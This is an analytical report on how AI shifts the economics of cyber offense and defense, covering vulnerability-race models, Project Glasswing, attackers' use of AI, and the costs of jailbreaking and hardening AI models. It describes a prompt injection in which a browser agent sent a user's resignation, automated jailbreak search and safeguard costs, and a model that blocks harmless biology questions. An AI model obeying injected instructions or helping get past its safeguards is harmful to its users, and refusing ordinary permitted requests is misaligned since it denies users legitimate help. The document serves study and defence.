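- *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Mythos. Even with the right file in front of it, GPT-5.5 found two of them again, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 none.
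- *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, repeated identical scans five times. Of the flaws known from the company's own scanner that the models found at all, 85% turned up in all five runs. Only 14% of the models' additional reports did, and about half of those appeared just once.

Models thus find the easy flaws reliably and the others partly by luck. An attacker using the same model as the defender will probably find the easy flaws too, but needs many runs or a different model to find the rest.

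Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the defender benefits when the two sides find more of the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and the defender fixes its 50 at once. If the discoveries are independent, the attacker is left with about 25 flaws to use. If both sides find the same 50, the attacker is left with none. If the fixes come too late, the attacker can use all 50 in either case, so overlap helps only defenders who can install fixes quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous" because more searching may favor attackers while greater overlap favors defenders.

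### Attackers who respond to the defense

So far, the attacker's effort has been fixed, but in Majumdar and Chavan's full model, the attacker sees how much the defender spends and then decides how hard to search. More defense can make the attacker work harder, because winning the race then takes more searching. With the paper's illustrative values and an unchanged speed of repair, raising the defender's discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's best level of effort from 0.75 to 1. The chance of a compromise still falls, from 75% to 50%. At a discovery rate of 4, the attacker gives up.

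The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate $m$ and the rate of repair after a break-in $\mu$ satisfy

$$m \cdot \mu \geq \frac{v r}{c}$$

Here $v$ is what a working exploit earns the attacker per unit of time, $r$ is the productivity of each unit of the attacker's effort, and $c$ is the cost of that unit. Faster repair can substitute for better discovery because it shortens the time an attacker can profit from a break-in. It can also help when it doesn't deter anyone. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's comparisons, two ways of spending both left a 58% chance of compromise, but the one that paid for faster repair cut the average time under the attacker's control by more than half. None of their values come from real attacks. Majumdar and Chavan also show that a defender may sensibly stop short of deterrence if deterrence would cost more than the losses it prevents.

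Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that attackers can aim their own investment at whatever defenses are in place, for example by training malware to evade a particular detector. The probability of a breach in this model is

$$q = \frac{q_0 h}{q_0 h + (1 - q_0)(1 + \delta d s)}$$

where $q_0$ is the probability before either side uses AI, $d$ is the defender's investment and $s$ is how much useful information the defender's monitoring provides. The attacker's investment raises $h$, the strength of the attacks, and lowers $\delta$, the effectiveness of the defender's AI. Lowering $\delta$ is worthless if there is no defense to weaken, so the defender's spending can raise the return on the attacker's next dollar.

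In an invented example, $q_0$ is 50%, and a small investment by the attacker strengthens attacks by 1% and weakens defenses by 5%.

| Defense in place ($\delta d s$) | Chance of a breach | Increase from the attacker's investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 points |
| 2 | 25% | 0.83 points |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.44 points |
| 30 | 3.1% | 0.19 points |

A moderate defense more than triples the attacker's return on this investment, while a very strong one brings it back down. More defense still lowers the chance of a breach at any given level of attacker spending, so it also lowers the attacker's best possible profit. But a company that expects attackers to keep spending the same amount will overestimate what its own spending achieves.

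Defenders can limit this effect by attacking their own systems with AI, but Bono argues that they can't remove it, because attackers adapt immediately while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything. Sharing information between systems may help more. If a company spreads a fixed monitoring capacity over ten separate systems, attackers' investment becomes ten times as effective, relative to the company's, as it would be against one system. The factor falls to 1.8 if information from each system is half as useful on the others, and the disadvantage disappears if it is fully useful. Bono expects companies to share too little with each other because most of the benefit goes to others, though this is an economic argument that the model doesn't prove.

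All these models put a single flaw or a single contest between the attacker and success. Many targets have several layers of defense. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attacks gets through $n$ defenses, each of which fails with probability $p$:

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

If an attack must get past ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have a combined 0.1% chance of success. If attackers made a million times as many attempts, about 17 more equally weak defenses would keep the risk that low. As in the simple race, speeding up attack and detection equally doesn't change each attack's chance of success. It lets attackers try more often, but a few more layers of defense make up for that.

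Lohn gets a similar result for attackers who learn from failure and never have to beat the same defense twice. Suppose there are 15 defenses, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that even one of 100,000 such attackers breaks all 15 undetected is less than 5%.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If one attack in a million gets around all of them at once, perhaps with a stolen administrator password, a million attacks have a 63% chance of at least one success, however many layers there are. Extra layers also cost money and slow down legitimate users. Some targets, such as a web service open to the internet, have few layers, so their safety depends much more on the race to find and fix each flaw.

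## Who has gained first

In a fast race, early access to a tool helps defenders a lot, but only if they also install fixes before attackers catch up. Some defenders got this head start in 2026. Gains have to be assessed separately for different kinds of defenders and attackers, because costs differ greatly between a browser maker and a hospital, and between a spy agency and a gang of thieves.

| Party | What AI has made cheaper | What still limits it |
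|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Finding flaws in almost any software | Checking the findings, and relying on others to fix them |
| Large software vendors | Finding and fixing flaws in their own products | Customers who install updates late |
| Volunteer maintainers | Finding flaws and drafting fixes | Hours available for review |
| Ordinary organizations with old systems | Little so far | Staff, downtime, and software that nobody updates |
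| States | Testing exploits and running spying campaigns | Detection, and AI companies that close their accounts |
| Criminals | Trying known attacks on many targets | Noisy tools, and the work of turning access into money |

### Project Glasswing and similar programs

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code or testing their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

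Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organizations, compared with up to $100 million in model credits. Participants could use the credits to fix vulnerabilities as well as find them, but a 25-to-1 ratio is odd when the scarce resource is people's time.

In June, the program added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, focusing on sectors such as power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The US government could also restrict access. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the White House effectively barred Anthropic from offering a new model to users outside the United States, and that Anthropic then withdrew the model entirely. This happened just as BT became the first UK company to announce it was taking part in Glasswing.

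On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets qualified security professionals use its most capable models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. The program now has three levels of access, and security teams can apply to join. Glasswing, which began by invitation, has become part of this program, and its members are moving to one of the three levels.

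OpenAI also planned to limit its Astra model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, while releasing the rest of the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold.

Programs like these have to check who is asking, because an attacker and an honest tester might send the same request. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group that told Google's model Gemini to act as a network security expert examining routers for flaws.

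### Who fixed what

By May 22, 2026, when Anthropic published its first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

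Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its candidate reports there as high- or critical-severity.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate reports from the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
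| Reported to maintainers, including 175 that only the model had rated | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

About three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic's April sample had suggested the ratings were more accurate, since contractors agreed exactly with 89% of them.

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and 455 were still open. Anthropic puts the average time to fix one at two weeks, but that average may cover only flaws already fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic points out that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

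Later counts did not settle the matter. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 fixes in early June. After five months, Anthropic reported 421 fixes, but VulnCheck could not match this number to the entries in Anthropic's own ledger. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Keeping unfixed flaws secret protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much the program has achieved.

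Companies that repaired their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process. The comparison is loose because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Still, the customers had a weaker model than Glasswing's members, so the volunteers were not held back by a lack of access to the best model.

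Large vendors, which have paid staff and control their own releases, have probably gained the most so far. In November, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He added that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Linux is open source, but many of its developers work for companies that depend on it.

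### Cryptographic weaknesses that no patch can fix

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview helped find. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other applied to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

The two leading companies handled their next discoveries differently. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models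 from helping to develop attacks on cryptography.

According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards, and eight large technology companies had backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of warnings in which cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

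The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so every affected organization has to replace the method rather than correct a line of code. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Most other organizations know less about the problem and have fewer engineers, so they will probably take longer, and secrecy helps them only if it lasts until they finish.

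This early advantage may not last. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, and they acknowledge in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Restricting the findings gives defenders time, but nobody outside a small group can estimate how much.

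### What attackers have done with AI

The strongest evidence of AI use by attackers comes from the companies whose models they use. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean military group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to identify vulnerabilities and collect passwords, according to Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking*. Anthropic described this as the first publicly documented espionage campaign driven largely by autonomous AI. But a company can see only how people use its own models, so it will miss groups that run a downloaded one.

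In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals had a script that could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, if they had a valid user name and password. The tool's developer had written a mistaken assumption about whom to trust into the login code, a kind of mistake that a fuzzer would probably miss. The criminals were planning a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by discovering the exploit and alerting the vendor.

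Google inferred the use of AI from the script itself, which, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, contained overly explanatory comments, a made-up severity rating, and code patterns common in AI-written programs. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and had a model write the code. Google nevertheless has "high confidence" that AI supported both steps. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, thinks there are probably many more such cases. That is plausible because attackers can easily delete telltale comments, but a lack of traces isn't evidence that they used AI.

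Most of the recent growth in attacks seems to involve old weaknesses. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for red-teaming that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. They combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

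The most prominent framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. According to the NCSC, such frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although future ones may not be.

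The NCSC's message seems to have changed abruptly. On November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. That can be consistent with the reported rise in attacks, because an attack through a forgotten password or an unprotected interface doesn't need a newly discovered vulnerability. Part of the rise may also come from defenders learning to recognize Artex and similar tools.

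Attackers haven't yet used AI as effectively as the best models would allow. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw. The record so far is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when criminals can use models of that quality.

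### The case that attackers gain more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes the reasons. An exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal to learn from, and defense often has no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a faulty fix or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

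Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets or attacked everyone with the same crude tools. An AI agent can adapt an attack to each of thousands of victims and needs to succeed against only a few. Zhuo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Potter and others for the view that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. They conclude that defenders should build attacking agents of their own, use them only in closed test environments, and pass on what they learn to purely defensive tools.

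The argument would look weaker if organizations began to let AI change live systems without causing more outages, if the time to install fixes fell as fast as the time to build exploits, or if attempted attacks multiplied while successful ones did not. The last of these could happen if the new tools remain as noisy as the NCSC says they are.

### Organizations that used to escape notice

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is less concerned with the overall balance than with what it calls trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. Many of them have avoided serious attacks because nobody found them worth the effort. A simple condition shows why this may change. An attack is worth attempting if

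$$pV > c + F$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what a success would earn, $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $F$ is the expected cost of punishment per attempt. AI lowers $c$ by doing work that used to need people. According to the paper, AI is likely to lower $F$ too, because investigators often identify attackers by their habits, working hours and reused tools, and an AI agent reveals fewer of these clues.

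In an invented example, a skilled attacker spends $5,000 of working time on each attempt and succeeds one time in ten. With no risk of punishment, attacking is worthwhile only if the target is worth more than $50,000. An AI agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds one time in 100 lowers that threshold to $2,000. If each attempt also carries an expected punishment of $50, the agent's threshold rises to $7,000 while the skilled attacker's barely changes, so whether the police can trace attacks matters more as attacks get cheaper.

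Many organizations are poorly prepared. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

Larger companies can fall behind as well. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used and installed the fix within days, but it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days, and copied records on about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems. An agent that continuously tests every system it can reach is good at finding a forgotten application like this one.

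So far, the evidence fits this forecast better than any of the others, because the NCSC describes such attacks on long-tolerated weaknesses. The NCSC had predicted "a growing divide" between organizations that keep pace with AI and those that fall behind, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Breach data would count against the forecast if it showed that well-maintained organizations suffered as large an increase, or that cheap attacks still went mainly to rich targets. The damage could also be smaller than expected if the organizations that fall behind move to online services whose providers install the fixes for them.

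### The case that defenders gain later

Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain in the short term, especially if AI companies release models carelessly. They expect defenders to gain in the long run because developers can use the models to remove flaws from new code before shipping it. Old code also gets safer as fixes accumulate, and restricting a model's release gives defenders time to secure the most important systems first.

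This forecast is hard to refute because it has no date, but its reasoning can be tested on programs that developers have scanned with strong models before release. If the next generation of models finds as many serious flaws per line in those programs as in older programs, early scanning doesn't produce the expected advantage. A shorter-term test is whether Glasswing's members suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organizations that got access later, although the two groups may also differ in how attractive they are to attackers.

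Schneier says that the defenders' gain depends on quick repair, and that defenders who share their discoveries can split the cost of a search. Attackers spread their costs too, by using one exploit against many targets. This would get harder if organizations used more software that AI writes for them alone, since outsiders usually can't get a copy to study. Schneier also imagines networks that find and repair their own flaws, but notes that license terms would have to change, because vendors currently decide when their customers get fixes.

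The accounting model of Pesoli and colleagues supports the emphasis on repair, since cheaper searching doesn't change the cost of reviewing and fixing each flaw. Repair capacity is growing if maintainers fix a rising share of serious reports within 90 days and users install those fixes sooner. The figures from Glasswing's open-source work don't yet show this, but those from companies repairing their own code are more encouraging.

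If repair sped up but successful attacks did not decline, the forecast would be wrong about what limits attackers. Schneier expects some attackers to turn to stolen passwords and to deceiving users, perhaps with AI-generated voices or video, and no software update prevents that.

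## Automated red-teaming of AI models: the cost of attacking and of hardening

Attackers who want help from a leading model usually have to get past its safeguards first, so jailbreaking adds to the cost of their attacks on ordinary software. Developers try to make jailbreaks more expensive by attacking their own models and training them on the results. AI also does much of this work, and researchers have measured the cost to each side.

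### A loop of attack and retraining

Automated red-teaming usually runs an attack model, a target model and a judge in a loop. The judge scores each of the target's answers, and the attack model uses the score to write a better input. The developer then adds the successful inputs to the training data for the target or for a filter that guards it. Anyone who can query the target can run these attacks, but retraining it requires control of the model.

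OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. The main danger is prompt injection. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

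OpenAI trained its attack model by rewarding it for successful attacks. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. The model found kinds of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then retrained the agent and gave the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI doesn't say what the search cost or how much the retraining lowered the attacks' success rate. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

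The judge is less reliable than the sanitizers used in fuzzing, because it has to decide whether an answer would really help someone do harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automatic judging with human labels and found that the judge missed 11% of the successful jailbreaks about hacking and 33% of those about biology. A developer who relies on such a judge will leave some successful attacks out of the training data.

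### How success grows with the number of tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give 95%. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can automate them. At one cent per attempt, a success costs $10 on average.

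Measured curves tend to flatten earlier, because some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. In the invented example below, half of the requests succeed on average once in 100 tries and the other half once in 10,000. The middle column shows the results if every request had the average chance of success, about one in 200.

| Tries per request | Answered if all are equally hard | Answered if half are 100 times harder |
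|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 40% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

Returns diminish in fuzzing for the same reason. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work in which success rose roughly as a power law in the number of samples. A wide spread of difficulty produces this kind of slow rise.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. If they learn from failed attempts, $p$ rises during the search. They may also find a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a subject. They pay to find it once, and each answer after that costs about as much as an ordinary query.

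A count of tries also leaves out how much computing each try takes, which varies widely. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computing an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives the results for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request.

| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
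|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the model's parameters | 20 | 400 | 20-fold |
| Rewritten by an attack model after each failure | 16 | 39 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made templates | 8 | 23 | 2.8-fold |

Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running the bigger model, which has 14 times as many parameters and takes about 14 times as much computation. Only a little comes from needing more tries, so the increase overstates the gain in security. The two cheaper attacks became only modestly more expensive, probably because much of their cost comes from running the judge model, which was the same size in every test.

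None of these attacks costs much. The slowest runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 harmful requests, or about three minutes per request. At an assumed $2 an hour, each request costs about 10 cents. The attacked models are small and have few safeguards around them, so the figures are better evidence of how costs change than of the price of breaking a leading commercial system.

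### When both sides double their spending

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of attacking models with the cost of hardening them. The study mainly used classifiers, which sort texts into groups such as spam and not spam. An attack on a classifier has clearly worked when the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The largest classifier had 11.6 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the smallest.

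Researchers hardened a model over five rounds. In each round, they attacked the current version, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of these and ordinary texts. The attacks' success rate on several tasks fell from over 90% to below 20%.

Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computing an attacker needs, $A$, to keep a 2% success rate against a model hardened with an amount $D$. Within the range they tested, the relation was roughly

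$$A \propto D^{s}, \quad s < 1$$

For an invented value of $s = 0.5$, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides spend four times as much, the attacker succeeds more often. This held for every model size studied.

The exponent describes how the balance between attack and defense changes as spending grows, not which side spends more. Howe and colleagues ran each attack on a single text, whereas a defender hardens a model once against all attackers. An attacker who has to repeat the attack for every text may therefore spend far more in total than the defender, unless a universal jailbreak works across many texts.

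Larger models also needed to train on fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, although each round of training took more compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a sufficiently large hardened model might eventually take more compute than hardening it. But they are extrapolating from classifiers and a single method of defense, and the leading companies also put separate filters around their models.

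Canale reanalyzed the public data from this work for eight models with up to 2.6 billion parameters to estimate how much compute hardening takes to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10%. This compute grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger thus needs about four times as much compute for hardening and ten times as much for its original training. Hardening compute fell from about 0.3% of original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

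This supports the more hopeful half of Howe and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't contradict the other half. Canale's calculation holds the strength of the attack fixed, so it shows what it takes to resist today's attacker with a bigger model, but not what happens when the attacker's budget grows as well. The training also used the same kind of attack as the final test, which makes the defender's task easier than it would be in practice.

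### The price of breaking a leading model

Adam Gleave, a co-author of Howe's who heads the nonprofit FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about effective defenses, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of commercial models are a reason for more optimism, at least about some companies.

Timm and colleagues, who ran these tests, collected 67 known building blocks of jailbreaks and combined them in 1,500 ways. They chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. To save money, they tried every combination on a few harmful requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

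| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost for Grok at only $24 if the attacker wants help with hacking. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, since nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, only six times lower than Gemini's 1.8%. Part of the gap in dollars is therefore probably because the two stronger models cost more to query.

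The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the fixed cost of building one. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful. Their main result is how much the estimates differ between companies. An attacker can try several models, so the price that matters is that of the cheapest model capable of the task.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system they have tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Getting one leading system to help with biological misuse took 10 minutes. Doing the same with another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new kind of jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort.

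| System | Subject | Expert time | Cost at $100 to $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, first test | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | $17 to $42 |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | over 7 hours | over $700 to $1,750 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | $600 to $1,500 |

The result for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, which also reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards. A configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, according to the same report. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated these particular attacks.

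Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fixes may explain some of the difference from the institute's results, but the methods also differed greatly. The FAR.AI toolkit sends prepared inputs and never adjusts them to the target's answers, while the institute's experts adapt their attacks as they go. Defenses that developers tested only on fixed attacks have often done much worse against attackers who adapt. A few hours of an expert's time may therefore produce a universal jailbreak that $14,000 of random search does not find.

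In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so experts' time may not remain the limit on attacks.

The institute's measurements also give little reason to expect smarter models to be safer without added safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. How much a company invests in safeguards seems to matter much more, and companies invest unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse, but 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

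### Paying for safeguards in computing and refusals

A safeguard uses its owner's computing time and wrongly refuses some of users' harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures for both effects of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters it trains on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a defense that adds two filters to a model. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filters, compared with 14% without them. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and led it to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

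Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 each. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the version whose costs were published, so the human testing doesn't establish how secure that version is.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested designs that need less compute. In the next table, a "serious flaw" means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

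| Design | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | Ordinary requests refused | Serious flaws found | Attempts by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

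Most of the savings come from using the expensive filter less often. If the first filter costs $c_1$ per conversation, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of conversations, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

The small filter costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes about 10% of conversations on to it, so using both costs about 43% as much as running the larger filter on everything. The probe costs almost nothing because it is a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces. It passes on 5.5% of conversations, so replacing the small filter with the probe cuts the total to about 5.5% of the cost of running the larger filter on everything, about an eighth of what the two filters cost together.

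The new filters cost 3.5% as much as the older ones. If the older filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as they did in 2025, the new ones add less than 1%.

It is less certain that the cheapest design is also the most robust. At the rate for the separate filters, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the design with the small filter, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

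Even a successful jailbreak may leave an attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it to limit attackers.

For the most capable models, refused requests have become the larger burden. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was once enough to switch the user to a weaker model. On average, Fable's filters trigger such a switch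 in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported by Tech Jack Solutions. This rate is per session and the table's 0.05% is per request, so they aren't directly comparable, but the burden on users is clearly much heavier.

The filters also hinder security work. Anthropic wants Fable to help fix known flaws and investigate break-ins, but blocks it from penetration testing and writing exploits. It also blocks many requests it considers low-risk so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A security team without special access therefore loses some of the model's help with red-teaming, and estimates of computing costs don't include this loss.

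### What jailbreak bounties pay for

Companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, as software owners do for vulnerabilities. The $15,000 that Anthropic offered in its first classifier test seems generous only if we count the day or two that an expert needs for a successful search and ignore the searches that fail. The $50 figure for the run that found the old flaw in OpenBSD also leaves out the unsuccessful runs.

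One red-teamer spent 30 hours finding the only serious flaw in the cheapest design, work worth $3,000 to $7,500 at $100 to $250 an hour. All the red-teamers together spent about 1,736 hours, worth $174,000 to $434,000, so a $15,000 reward for that flaw would average less than $9 per hour worked. One discovery gives only a rough estimate of the average, but skilled people would need other reasons to take part, or a good chance of earning more than the average.

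Anthropic has since opened a program on HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock Fable's hacking abilities. Its announcement gives no reward amounts, but it proposes a scale from 0 to 4 for how severe a jailbreak is. The score depends on these questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to the tools attackers already have?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
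- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

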